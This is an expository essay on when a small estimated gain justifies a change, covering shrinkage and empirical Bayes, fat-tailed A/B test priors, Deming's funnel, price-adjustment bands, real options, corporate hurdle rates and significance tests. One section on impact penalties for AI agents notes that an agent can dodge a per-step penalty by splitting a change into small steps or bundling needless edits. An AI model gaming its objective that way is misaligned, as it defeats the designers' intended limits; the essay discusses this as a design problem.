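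Ordinary shrinkage does not correct enough when the shop tests one page repeatedly and reports only the highest result. Suppose it tests a worthless redesign ten times with σ = 2. The highest result averages about 3.1, and shrinkage still leaves an expected gain of 0.6 from a page that does nothing. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn of a similar problem at Meta, where engineers might test one change to a recommender system several times and then estimate its effect only from the tests it passed. García Rasines and Young (2022), in *Empirical Bayes and Selective Inference*, state that Bayesian estimates are immune to selection only if the selection acts on true effects and data together. A high winning score among ten different pages is partly a sign of a good page, but ten tests of the same page differ only in their error.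 Averaging all ten results solves the problem.

A wrong prior also makes the number of options matter again. Suppose the shop believes that the true effects of its redesigns have a spread of 2 when the spread is really 1. It will use a shrinkage factor of 0.5 instead of 0.2. If μ = 0, this causes no error on average for a page chosen at random, since its estimate is as likely to be negative as positive. But if the shop picks the page with the highest estimate, it will on average expect 0.95 and get 0.38 when choosing among three pages, and expect 1.72 and get 0.69 when choosing among ten. Dawid made the general point in a comment on Senn's 2013 article that the effect of the prior on the answer can be "enormously inflated" when people choose what to estimate after seeing the data.

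### Estimating the prior from past tests

Companies that run many tests can estimate the prior from their own records, an approach called empirical Bayes. Past estimates vary because true effects differ and because each estimate is noisy, so the simplest version subtracts the variance of the noise from the variance of the estimates. Suppose the shop has tested 200 bolder redesigns, each with a noise standard deviation of 2, and the estimates have a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 5. Noise accounts for 4 of the 5, so the variance of the true effects, τ², must be about 1. The records have to include every page the shop tested. If they list only the adopted ones, the average proposal will look far better than it is.

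The bar of 2.0 is imprecise because the estimate of τ² from 200 tests has a standard error of about 0.5. The bar for free changes would be 4.0 if the true τ² were 0.5, and 1.3 if it were 1.5.

An older result in classical statistics supports shrinkage without assuming any prior. For three or more normally distributed estimates with the same noise, the James–Stein estimator multiplies each one by

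1 − (p − 2)σ²/Σx²

where p is the number of estimates and Σx² is the sum of their squares. García Rasines and Young report that its expected total squared error is smaller than that of the raw estimates whatever the true effects are, which the statistician Bradley Efron called "the most striking theorem of post-war mathematical statistics". If the true effects do come from a normal prior with a mean of zero, the multiplier is on average equal to w. The theorem is a strong argument for shrinking forecasts. It does much less to justify a bar, since multiplying an estimate by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

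Tweedie's formula goes further and gives the posterior mean for a prior of any shape, as long as the noise is normal:

posterior mean = x + σ² × (slope of log m at x)

Here m(x) is the density of all the estimates, roughly the height of a smoothed histogram of past results. Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) credits Robbins with first reporting the formula in 1956 and examines it as a correction for selection bias. The correction works because the histogram shows which errors are more likely. If there are many more estimates just below x than just above it, a page that tested at x more probably has a true effect below x and a lucky error than a true effect above x and an unlucky one. The slope of m(x) is negative there, so the formula lowers the estimate.

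The formula agrees with the earlier calculation if the prior is normal. Estimates of the bolder redesigns then follow a normal curve with mean −0.5 and variance 5. At x = 1, the slope of the curve's logarithm is −1.5/5 = −0.3. Multiplying this slope by σ² = 4 gives a correction of −1.2, which reduces the estimate from 1 to −0.2.

To use the formula, the analyst needs only the slope of a curve fitted to results that the company already has. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes how geneticists do this with studies that estimate the effects of many genetic variants at once. They divide the range of results into intervals of equal width, count the results in each and fit a smooth curve to the counts. The curve is least reliable at the far right of the histogram, where the winners are, because there are few results there. The formula multiplies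 any error in the slope by σ², so for the bolder redesigns an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the expected gain by 0.4. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends the method to use other information about each case, so a company could compare a checkout test mainly with other checkout tests.

Coey and Cunningham (2019), in *Improving Treatment Effect Estimators Through Experiment Splitting*, shrink estimates without having to estimate the prior. They randomly split each past experiment in two and learn to predict the result of one half from the result of the other. Because the two halves have separate errors, only the real part of an effect helps with the prediction, so the fitted relationship shows how much to shrink. The method had 44% less mean squared prediction error than unshrunk estimates and 18% less than James–Stein.

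### Rare large effects

The normal prior shrinks every estimate by the same proportion, which matters a great deal for the bar. Many companies' results don't fit a normal prior. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) studied experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing and allowed for a prior with fat tails, in which very large effects are rare but much more common than under a normal curve. It found that a few outliers accounted for a large share of the gains, even though Bing was a mature product. Researchers have also reported fat tails at Facebook and eBay.

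Under a fat-tailed prior, small estimates should shrink a lot and very large ones hardly at all. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (2026) reproduces this pattern by mixing several normal distributions, and a mixture of two shows how it works. Suppose 95% of changes are minor, with true effects that have a standard deviation of 0.2 standard errors, and 5% are major, with a standard deviation of 3 standard errors. An estimate of one standard error almost certainly comes from a minor change, so it should shrink to 6% of its original size. At three standard errors, the two kinds of change are about equally likely, and the estimate should shrink to 43%. At five, the change is almost certainly major, and the estimate should shrink only to 90%.

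Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, calculate the threshold for acting on an estimated gain, using a prior close to the one they estimated for Bing. They measure effects as percentage improvements in a key metric. The average idea is very slightly harmful, and the scale of the true effects is only 0.003%. A typical experiment has about 20 million users and a standard error of 0.0224%, so even in a test this large, the estimate for an ordinary idea is mostly noise.

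The table compares their bars, in standard errors, with the bars the formula gives for a normal prior with roughly the same mean and variance as the Bing data.

| Cost of acting, as an equivalent gain | Bar with the fat-tailed prior | Bar with the normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.01% | 2.39 | 1.20 |
| 0.05% | 3.61 | 5.69 |

Under the fat-tailed prior, the bar for a free change is 0.47 standard errors, which corresponds to a p-value of 32% and is far more lenient than the conventional 5%. A cost equivalent to a gain of 0.01% raises the bar to 2.39 standard errors, or a p-value of 0.85%, which is stricter than the convention. Most modest positive results under such a prior come from ideas that do almost nothing, so even a small cost makes acting on them a mistake. Multiplying the cost by five raises the bar by only another half, because an estimate above three standard errors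 is increasingly likely to reflect a real gain.

At a cost of 0.01%, a company that wrongly assumed a normal prior would adopt changes with estimated gains of 1.20 standard errors that it should reject. At a cost of 0.05%, it would reject changes with estimated gains of 4 or 5 standard errors that are probably among its best. Azevedo and colleagues therefore advise companies to find out whether their effects have fat tails before building anything more elaborate.

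Mudd and colleagues found in simulations that when the tails are heavy enough, shrinking every estimate by the same proportion can be worse than not shrinking at all. Their method widens the prior for larger estimates by replacing its variance, τ², with (x² + τ²)/4, where x is the estimate. With τ = 1 and σ = 2, it keeps 11% of an estimate of 1 and 86% of an estimate of 10, while the ordinary formula keeps 20% of both.

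A test of the new method used 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new participants. Unshrunk estimates differed from the repeat results by 0.00128 on average. Uniform shrinkage reduced this average difference by 12%, and the new method reduced it by 21%. The repeats were noisy too, so no method could have reduced the difference to zero.

Meta's version sets the prior mean to zero, so for free changes it improves the forecasts without altering which changes beat the default.

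## The case for charging each change for its cost

Even a perfectly measured gain can be too small to act on. Suppose the shop knew that a new checkout page would bring in exactly 0.05 extra orders per 1,000 visitors, and that switching to it would cost the equivalent of 0.1 orders per 1,000 visitors. The estimate would need no shrinking, but the shop should still keep its old page. On this view, the main reason to reject small gains is that changes cost something, so anyone setting a threshold should start by working out that cost.

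### What goes into the cost

The cost of making the change is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a new page takes £2,000 of a developer's time, each order earns the shop £10, and 2 million people will see the page before the shop replaces it. The shop needs 200 extra orders to recover its money, so c is 0.1 orders per 1,000 visitors. If only 200,000 people will see the page, c is 1.0. With the shop's original prior (μ = −0.1, τ = 0.5), only about one proposal in 70 would repay this higher cost. A small shop should therefore leave its page alone in some cases where a large one should change it.

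The obvious expense of a change may be only a small part of its total cost. A supermarket that changes a price has to print a new label and pay staff to put it up, supervise the work and deal with mistakes. Diaby and Morozumi (2019), in *Sectoral Heterogeneities in Price Rigidity and Returns to Scale*, cite estimates that changing prices costs firms between 0.22% and 1.22% of revenue.

Unlike the cost of implementing a change, the cost of reviewing a proposal has usually been paid by the time the shop sees the estimate. It therefore shouldn't affect the bar, though it does affect whether the test was worth running. In a model by Alvarez, Lippi and Paciello, an agent likewise pays one fixed cost to observe a situation and another to adjust it. When the bolder redesigns were worse than the default on average and cost 0.3 each to implement, the shop earned at best 0.007 per proposal. If each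 review costs more than that, the shop should stop inviting proposals, but the bar for a redesign it has already tested is still 3.5.

Other costs are missing from the estimate because nobody measured them. A new page might raise orders but also increase returns or calls to customer service. The shop should subtract what it expects these side effects to cost. It should also count unmeasured benefits, since a clearer page might reduce calls. Otherwise, its bar for making a change will be too high.

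### Correcting a process that is on target

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to show how unnecessary corrections, which the Deming Institute says he called "tampering", can make a process worse. Someone drops marbles through the funnel, one at a time, onto a sheet of paper marked with a target, and each marble comes to rest a short, random distance away. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* quotes the four rules that Deming compared in 1986. The first is to leave the funnel over the target. The second is to move the funnel after each miss by the same distance in the opposite direction, so if a marble lands 2 cm to the right, the funnel moves 2 cm to the left.

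The second rule doubles the variance, as Advantive's *Statistical Process Control 101* warns. If the first random miss is e₁, the funnel moves to −e₁. The second marble, with a random miss of e₂, lands at e₂ − e₁. Correcting for that moves the funnel to −e₂, and the third marble lands at e₃ − e₂. Every later marble also lands at the difference between two independent misses, and the variance of that difference is the sum of their variances. The typical distance from the target therefore rises by 41%. Correcting only a fifth of each miss would still add 11% to the variance.

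Deming's fourth rule is worse because the misses accumulate. Each time, the funnel goes over the spot where the last marble came to rest, and after 100 drops the typical distance from the target is ten times what it was after the first.

Moving the funnel costs nothing in this experiment. The harm comes entirely from treating noise as real error, which shrinkage prevents. Every miss is noise, so the shrinkage factor is zero and the right response to any single miss is to leave the funnel where it is. The experiment shows why people should not act on noise, but it doesn't show that a real improvement must exceed some minimum size to justify action.

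This argument also depends on a stable process. Macgregor (1990) objected in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* that stability is uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had produced excellent results for decades. If a reactor's temperature drifts, a deviation is likely to persist, and ignoring it would let the error grow.

If a process drifts and each adjustment has a fixed cost, the operator has to choose between adjusting constantly and tolerating some error. According to *Multivariate bounded process adjustment schemes*, the best policy for a single variable is a dead band, in which the operator leaves the process alone until the deviation crosses a limit. The operator ignores smaller deviations even though they are real.

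A band can make sense even when adjustments are free, if they are imprecise. If each adjustment typically misses the target by a, adjusting replaces a deviation of e with one of about a, which helps only if e is larger than a. A shop whose developers tend to introduce a small bug with every new page has this problem, and should include the expected damage in c.

Some costs grow with the size of the adjustment. The statistician George Box noted that control schemes designed to minimise the error in the output can require excessive adjustment, and that accepting slightly more variance in the output allows far less adjustment. Suppose a process moves by a random amount each hour, and the operator can measure its deviation from the target exactly. Correcting 80% of each deviation instead of all of it raises the variance of the output by 4% but cuts the variance of the adjustments by a third.

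### Why small costs justify wide bands

The economist Avinash Dixit showed that even a very small fixed cost can justify a wide band, the range in which doing nothing is best. *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1991) derives approximate formulas for this range. In one model, a firm decides when to change its price. The ideal price moves at random, and the firm loses profit when its actual price is too far from it.

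Let the lost profit per month be S times the square of the gap, let v be the typical movement of the gap in a month, and let K be the cost of changing the price. The firm resets its price to the ideal whenever the gap reaches h in either direction. Starting from zero, the gap takes h²/v² months on average to get there, so the firm spends an average of Kv²/h² a month on price changes. Over the same period the squared gap averages h²/6, so the lost profit averages Sh²/6 a month. Ignoring interest, the total is smallest when

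h⁴ = 6v²K/S

The width of the band is therefore proportional to the fourth root of the cost, so the cost must fall by a factor of 16 for the band to halve in width.

Diaby and Morozumi apply the formula with a monthly movement of 3% and a cost of 1% of a month's revenue. The band is 5.8% or 8.0% on either side of the ideal price, depending on how quickly a firm's profit falls as its price moves away from that ideal. The table shows how the narrower band changes as the cost falls. For comparison, the last column gives the gap at which one month's lost profit would equal the cost of changing the price.

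| Cost of a price change, as a share of monthly revenue | Best band | Average time between changes | Gap at which a month's loss equals the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ±5.8% | 3.8 months | 4.6% |
| 0.1% | ±3.3% | 1.2 months | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | ±1.8% | 11 days | 0.5% |

At the lowest cost of changing its price, the firm lets the price get 1.8% away from the ideal before acting, although a full month at that gap would lose it 16 times the cost of the change. Waiting makes sense because the gap is unlikely to last a month. The ideal price might move back, or move further away and make a second change necessary.

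Such bands can produce what Dixit calls hysteresis, in which a temporary shift has a permanent effect. For example, a brief rise in costs may push a firm past the edge of its band and lead it to raise its price, and the new price may remain after costs fall.

The fourth-root rule doesn't always hold. *Small and large price changes and the propagation of monetary shocks* (Alvarez, Le Bihan and Lippi, 2013) adds occasional, random chances to change the price for free. The band's width still follows the fourth root of the cost when the cost is small, but it follows the square root when the cost is large, and volatility then no longer affects it. A shop that occasionally rebuilds its whole site could make small corrections during the rebuild, so between rebuilds it would make a correction only if the loss from waiting for the next one was likely to exceed the cost of correcting now.

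These bands apply to corrections that later events may make obsolete. If a better checkout page stays better for as long as the shop uses it, its gain only has to exceed c, and the fourth root does not justify a higher threshold.

### Changes that are hard to undo

Another cost of an irreversible change is the lost chance to wait and decide with better information. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%.

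If the firm builds now, it can expect sales worth $1,100 today, for a profit of $300. If it waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is worth $386 today. The delay alone would cost the firm about $27, but being able to abandon the project if the price falls is worth about $114. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now has a large expected gain.

Building immediately would be worthwhile only if the factory cost less than $642, which means its expected value would have to be more than about 1.7 times its cost. If the firm had to choose between building now and never building, any positive expected profit would be enough, and Claxton's rule would apply unchanged.

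A firm also needs a smaller expected gain to justify an investment it can undo. If the firm could sell the $800 factory for more than $740 after a price fall, it should build at once, because it would lose little by being wrong. An online shop can usually restore an old checkout page in minutes, so giving up the option to wait adds little to the cost of trying a new one. Moving the warehouse is harder to undo, so giving up that option adds more to its cost.

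McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, solved a more general version in which the value of a project never settles down. Pindyck's account of their model treats the chance to invest as an option, like the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Let V be the value of the completed project and I its cost. If V follows a random walk in percentage terms, the option is worth aV^β, where a is a constant and β depends on the interest rate r, the project's annual payout rate δ and its volatility v:

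β = ½ − (r − δ)/v² + √[((r − δ)/v² − ½)² + 2r/v²]

At the point where the firm should invest, the option must be worth exactly what investing yields, so aV^β = V − I. The two curves must also have the same slope there, or the firm could do better by acting slightly earlier or later, so βaV^(β−1) = 1. Combining the two equations gives

V = I × β/(β − 1)

With an interest rate and payout rate of 4% and volatility of 20% a year, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. McDonald and Siegel found the same multiple in their simulations and called the values that produced it "surprisingly reasonable". The next table keeps the interest rate at 4% and varies the other assumptions.

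| Volatility | Payout rate | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1.4 |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0 |
| 30% | 4% | 2.8 |
| 20% | 8% | 1.4 |
| 30% | 8% | 1.8 |

A higher payout rate lowers the bar because a firm that waits gives up more income. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* (2020) points out that riskier projects normally have to offer higher returns, and that this can outweigh the greater value of waiting. Uncertainty therefore doesn't always discourage investment, contrary to a common claim. In the table, raising volatility from 20% to 30% lifts the bar from 2.0 to 2.8 if nothing else changes. If the payout rate also rises from 4% to 8%, the bar falls to 1.8.

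These results hold even if a firm does not dislike risk and has not overestimated the project. The firm knows exactly what the project is worth today but not how that value will change, so a more accurate estimate of today's value would not lower the threshold for investing.

The same reasoning applies to giving up an investment. In *Investment and Hysteresis*, Dixit (1992) observed that firms often wait to invest until prices are well above their long-run average cost, and keep loss-making businesses open for long periods. A firm that closes a plant loses the chance to profit if conditions improve. The option to wait therefore gives a firm a reason to keep what it already has, even a factory it would not build today.

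### What companies require of new investments

Companies seem to require more than a positive expected gain. Most large firms have a hurdle rate, the lowest expected return at which they will approve a project. The standard textbook advice is to set it equal to the firm's cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders could get from other investments of similar risk.

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected firms' hurdle rates and costs of capital from conference calls between managers and investors. They and their assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls held between 2002 and 2021. The hurdle rates averaged 15.7%, and the firms' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4%. On a 2014 call, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9% or 9.5% and its hurdle rate at 15%.

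Many firms leave overheads, such as the work a new project creates at headquarters, out of their forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. This seems to account for more than half of the average gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital. Among firms that did count all overheads, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%, about 3 percentage points above the cost of capital.

Scarce staff may explain part of the rest. Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues surveyed chief financial officers for *Why do firms use high discount rates?* (2016). The 127 firms that replied had an average hurdle rate of 15% and an average cost of capital of about 8%, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?*. Firms with high hurdles tended to have plenty of cash and little debt, so a shortage of money was not the reason. Firms that lacked managers or workers appeared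 to turn down profitable projects to keep people free for better ones.

The shop would face a similar choice if its developers could build only one in ten of the pages it proposed. Even with exact measurements and no other costs, it should accept only pages worth at least 0.54 extra orders per 1,000 visitors. A page worth 0.3 would increase orders, but it would take the place of a better one.

The option to wait may also help explain firms' hurdle rates. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, found that proxies for the value of waiting for better opportunities explained 35% of the variation in hurdle rates between firms, while a standard measure of market risk explained 10%. Growing firms had higher hurdle rates even though their capital was cheaper. Gormsen and Huber also found that increases in risk raised hurdle rates more at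 firms whose assets were hard to resell, as the theory predicts.

But firms rarely revise their hurdle rates when the cost of capital changes, as they would if they calculated them from the value of waiting. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, report that changes in the cost of capital have almost no effect on hurdle rates within two years. In the United States, the gap between the two grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, largely because capital became cheaper and firms didn't lower their hurdle rates. Many managers said that a stable hurdle rate discourages executives from pursuing growth for its own sake. Firms with little competition widened the gap most, perhaps because they could afford to.

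These rates affect how much firms invest. When the gap at a firm widened by 1 percentage point, its investment rate over the next year was 0.8 percentage points lower. This effect doesn't show that the hurdles are set at the right level. Over the same two decades, American firms invested much less than standard models predicted, and the growing gap can account for most of the shortfall.

Executives may also raise a hurdle because they expect forecasts to be too optimistic. In that case, the extra points correct for the optimizer's curse and are not a cost. Gormsen and Huber found that firms with higher hurdles reported higher returns on their projects, which any of these explanations would predict.

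### Penalties for change in AI systems

AI researchers have built a similar charge into the objectives of artificial agents. An agent that maximises a score has a reason to make any change that raises the score, however slightly, and whatever else the change disturbs. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues gave the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path because the objective mentions only the box. Designers cannot list everything an agent should leave alone, so some have proposed a general charge for disturbance. The agent then maximises

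gain − λ × size of the change

where λ is a number that the designer chooses.

Measuring a change requires a baseline. If the baseline is the state of the room at the start, the robot has a reason to stop people from moving things. Comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing avoids that problem. In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed measuring how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Breaking the vase would then carry a large penalty, because the robot could no longer achieve any goal that requires the vase to be intact.

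Developers of language models have used a related penalty in training. They reward the model for answers that get high ratings and subtract λ times a measure of how far its answer probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The result is highest when each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(reward/λ) and the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose the original model gives two answers equal probability and λ is 0.1. If the reward for one answer is 0.1 higher than for the other, its probability rises to 73%. If the reward is only 0.01 higher, the probability still rises, but only to 52.5%, and any smaller gain would also raise it slightly.

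The shape of a penalty determines whether it creates a band of inaction. Suppose a setting is a distance e from its ideal value, and moving it by d reduces the loss from e² to (e − d)². The table shows the best move under three kinds of penalty, all with λ = 1.

| Penalty | Best move if e = 0.4 | Best move if e = 2 | Deviations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ × d² | 0.2 | 1.0 | none |
| λ × d | 0 | 1.5 | up to 0.5 |
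| λ for any move | 0 | 2.0 | up to 1.0 |

A squared penalty is close to zero for tiny changes, so it makes an agent's changes smaller without stopping it from pursuing tiny gains. If the penalty applies to each step separately, the agent can also avoid most of it by dividing a large change into small ones. Ten equal steps incur a tenth of the penalty for a single change of the same total size. With a fixed penalty per change, an agent can instead reduce its total penalty by bundling many unnecessary edits into one change.

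Choosing λ is harder than choosing c, because the shop can look up what it pays its developers but has no comparable figure for disturbance. If λ is too low, the robot breaks the vase, and if it is too high, the robot never moves the box. One could start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. This finds the smallest disturbance that gets the job done only if the measure of size reflects what people care about. In software, renaming a variable might alter 400 lines and do no harm, while a single wrong character could stop every customer from logging in. A designer who can estimate the reviewer's time and the risk of a fault directly should charge the agent for those instead of for the number of lines.

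### Telling a cost from a prior

People who refuse small gains often give cost as the reason when they really doubt the estimate. The two reasons can produce the same bar today, but they respond differently to better evidence. The earlier formula for the bar, which assumes a normal prior, is the same as

c + (c − μ) × σ²/τ²

The second term shrinks as the noise falls and disappears when the measurement is exact, but the first term stays. With the shop's original numbers, the bar changes as follows.

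| Noise σ | Visitors needed per version | Bar if the change is free | Bar if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58,000 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 232,000 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 928,000 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0 | no finite number | 0 | 0.10 |

At the usual noise level, the cost of a change accounts for only 0.1 of the 0.9 bar. The rest depends on how unreliable the estimate is, so it should shrink as more visitors see the page. A shop that treated the whole 0.9 as a cost would keep rejecting good pages even after it had enough visitors to identify them.

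The simplest test is to ask whoever wants a minimum estimated gain whether they would still reject a change that falls short of it if they knew the change's exact effect. If they would, they should be able to say what the change costs and who bears that cost. If they wouldn't, they object to the evidence, and they should accept a lower minimum when the evidence improves.

A company with good records can run the same test on its past decisions. Suppose the shop has usually required an estimate of 0.9 when σ was 1 and 0.3 when σ was 0.5. The bar fell by 0.6 while σ² fell by 0.75, so the slope is 0.8, and extending the line to σ² = 0 gives an implied cost of 0.1. If the shop had required 0.9 in both cases, the implied cost would be 0.9, which it could compare with its developers' bills. The line is straight only for a normal prior, but the bar also approaches the cost c as σ² approaches 0 for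 the fat-tailed priors that Azevedo and colleagues studied.

The value of waiting may or may not depend on uncertainty in the current estimate. If the shop is waiting for more visitors to reveal how good a page already is, waiting has no value once it knows. If Pindyck's firm is waiting to see next year's widget price, waiting can still be valuable even if the firm knows today's price exactly. For corporate hurdle rates, the test would be to compare projects with uncertain revenue and projects with revenue fixed by contract. A premium for optimistic forecasts should be smaller for the contracted projects, while a charge for headquarters' time should be the same for both.

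### Whether an invented cost is only a bias

Claxton's supporters could reply that anyone who prefers the status quo can invent a cost large enough to protect it. Their objection is fair when someone chose the cost only because small changes felt unwise. A real cost needs a basis other than the wish to reject the proposal, and the shop should be able to estimate it before seeing the result.

A real cost can also be negative. Suppose the old checkout page needs constant repairs, and switching to the new one would save the shop the equivalent of 0.2 orders per 1,000 visitors. Then c is −0.2, and with exact measurements the shop should switch even if the new page loses 0.1 orders per 1,000 visitors. People who count the costs of changing but never the costs of keeping things as they are have a bias towards inaction, even if each cost they count is accurate.

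Bostrom and Ord accepted the cost of switching as an answer to the reversal test. The shop can give that answer only if it can identify a real cost, which it can't do if the switch takes one click.

Charging for a cost that doesn't exist can lose nearly as much value as ignoring a real one. One example is the bolder redesigns that are as good as the default on average (μ = 0, τ = 1, σ = 2). If changes are free but the shop charges 0.3 for each one, its bar for adopting a change rises from zero to 1.5, and it loses 0.036 orders per 1,000 visitors for every proposal it tests, or 20% of the value. If changes really cost 0.3 but the shop treats them as free, it loses 0.039 per proposal.

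## The case for requiring proof of improvement

Shrinkage requires a prior, and many decision-makers have none that they trust. A shop that has tested only five pages can hardly estimate how good its proposals usually are. A drug regulator could ask drug companies how well their new drugs usually work, but the companies have a reason to exaggerate. On this view, these decision-makers should keep the default until a test shows, with a small and known risk of error, that a change is better.

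### The bar a test sets

The usual tool is a significance test at a fixed level. The shop decides what share of worthless pages it is willing to let through, say 2.5%, and adopts a page only if

x > zσ

where z is the point on a standard normal curve with 2.5% of the area to its right, which is 1.96. This is the conventional 5% test, which divides its 5% equally between unusually high and unusually low estimates. A one-sided test puts the whole 5% on the high side and has a bar of 1.64σ. Neither μ nor τ appears in the formula. Whatever kind of proposals the shop receives, a page with no effect passes 2.5% of the time and a harmful one passes less often.

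The shop can apply the same rule by subtracting zσ from the estimate to get a lower confidence bound. This bound exceeds the true effect in only 2.5% of tests, so the shop adopts a page if the bound is above zero. If a page tests at +3 with σ = 2, the bound is −0.92 and the shop keeps its old page. If σ = 1, the bound is 1.04 and the shop switches. When a change has a cost c, the bound must be above c, so the estimate must be above c + zσ.

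This guarantee limits the share of worthless pages that pass, but a large share of the pages that pass may still be worthless. The bolder redesigns, for example, are half an order worse than the default on average (μ = −0.5, τ = 1, σ = 2). Only 2.4% of them clear the bar of 3.92, but 27% of those that do are still worse than the default. The shop can calculate the 27% only if it knows the prior.

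### Why the bar rises with the number of tries

If the shop tests ten worthless pages at this level, there is a 22% chance that at least one will pass. To keep the overall risk at 2.5%, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the risk by the number of pages. Each of the ten pages is then tested at 0.25%, which raises the threshold from 1.96σ to 2.81σ. With 100 pages, the threshold is 3.48σ. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) uses the same division in a lower confidence bound for choosing among decision rules.

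Shrinkage with a known prior needs no such correction. Without a prior, the shop has to allow for the possibility that all 100 pages have zero true gain. In that case, at least one page would still show an estimated gain above 1.96σ 92% of the time.

The same problem arises when attempts are made one after another, as in AI systems that repeatedly revise themselves. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) accepts updates to a team of AI agents only on the basis of a lower confidence bound. It halves the permitted chance of error in each round, so the total stays within the original limit however many rounds there are. With a limit of 5%, an estimated gain must exceed 1.96σ in the first round, 2.73σ in the fourth and 3.90σ in the tenth. Later improvements therefore have to be larger than early ones, or researchers have to measure them more precisely.

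### Proposers who know more than the judge

People choose what to propose, and a lenient rule may attract worse ideas, but so far the shop has treated its proposals as if they arrived at random. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, derives a significance level solely from how the rule affects what people propose.

Suppose an outside agency designs pages for the shop. It pays £500 to test a page and earns a £5,000 bonus if the shop adopts it. The agency knows whether its page is any good, and the shop does not. If the shop adopts every page with a positive estimate, a worthless page has a 50% chance of earning the bonus, so the agency can expect £2,500 for its £500. It could produce such pages all year. If worthless pages pass less than 10% of the time, testing them loses money and the agency stops submitting them. In general, the test level should be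 no higher than

cost of the test to the proposer ÷ proposer's benefit from approval

For the agency, this ratio is 10% and the bar is 1.28σ. A stricter test would also keep out good pages. At the conventional bar of 1.96σ, a page whose true improvement is below 0.68σ has less than a 10% chance of passing, so the agency would not test it.

To use this rule, the shop only has to know the agency's costs and bonus and commit to the rule in advance. It doesn't need a prior. Tetenov proves that the rule is minimax, meaning that it makes the shop's worst possible expected result as good as possible. Without strategic proposers, a minimax decision-maker would never approve anything, since any approval might do harm. Here the rule deters the agency from proposing bad pages, so the worst expected result is zero and the shop can still adopt good ones.

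A shop with a prior should be slightly more lenient. At a level of exactly 10%, only good pages are proposed. If the shop lowers the bar a little, the additional pages proposed are barely harmful, while every good page has a better chance of passing. The best bar approaches Tetenov's as the share of bad ideas among possible proposals approaches 100%. Tetenov considers this pessimism reasonable because bad ideas are easy to produce and nobody can observe the proposals that existing tests deter.

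*Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* (Tetenov, 2017) applies the ratio to new drugs. The final stage of trials cost an average of $119.2 million. Tetenov takes the profit from an approved drug to be $802 million, the average research spending per approved drug, because an earlier study found the two to be about equal. The ratio is 14.9%, which gives a bar of 1.04σ. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, so their ratio is 2.7%, close to the conventional level. The convention is therefore about right for a potential blockbuster but too strict for an average drug, at least if approval depends on a single trial.

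By the same argument, whether the bar should rise with the number of tries depends on how much the extra tries cost. Suppose the agency can test ten pages for the same £500. At a level of 10%, ten worthless pages would earn the agency £5,000 on average, so the shop has to test each one at 1%. If every extra page costs another £500, the original 10% is still enough. In *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus conclude more generally that a Bonferroni correction is right when research costs are fixed, and that no correction is needed when they grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses.

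This reasoning does not apply to proposers who risk nothing. The shop's own designers might want their pages adopted, but if the shop pays for the tests, the ratio is zero and no usable test will deter them. The shop would have to give them something to lose, such as a limited amount of traffic for each team's tests.

The rule can also fail when proposers are unsure how good their innovations are. Tetenov gives an example in which approval is worth 0 to the proposer if the innovation is harmful, 1 if it is useless and 10 if it is good. A trial costs 0.5, so the test level is 50%. A proposer who thinks the innovation has a 90% chance of being harmful will still run the trial because the possible reward is so large, and the regulator should expect to lose from that application. The rule works for uncertain proposers only under further conditions, one of which is that their reward does not rise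 faster and faster with quality.

The judge can also infer some of the missing prior from a proposer's decision to pay for a trial. If the agency spends £500 for a chance at £5,000, it must believe its page has at least a 10% chance of passing. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) develops a testing procedure that reveals a proposer's private beliefs in this way, so the judge can use them in a Bayesian calculation.

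### How much worse harm would have to be

Many people defend strict tests because they think doing harm is worse than missing a benefit. How strict a test this justifies depends on how much worse. Someone who counts only the number of mistakes would choose a one-sided 5% test if wrongly adopting a change were 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. For a 1% test, it would have to be 99 times as bad.

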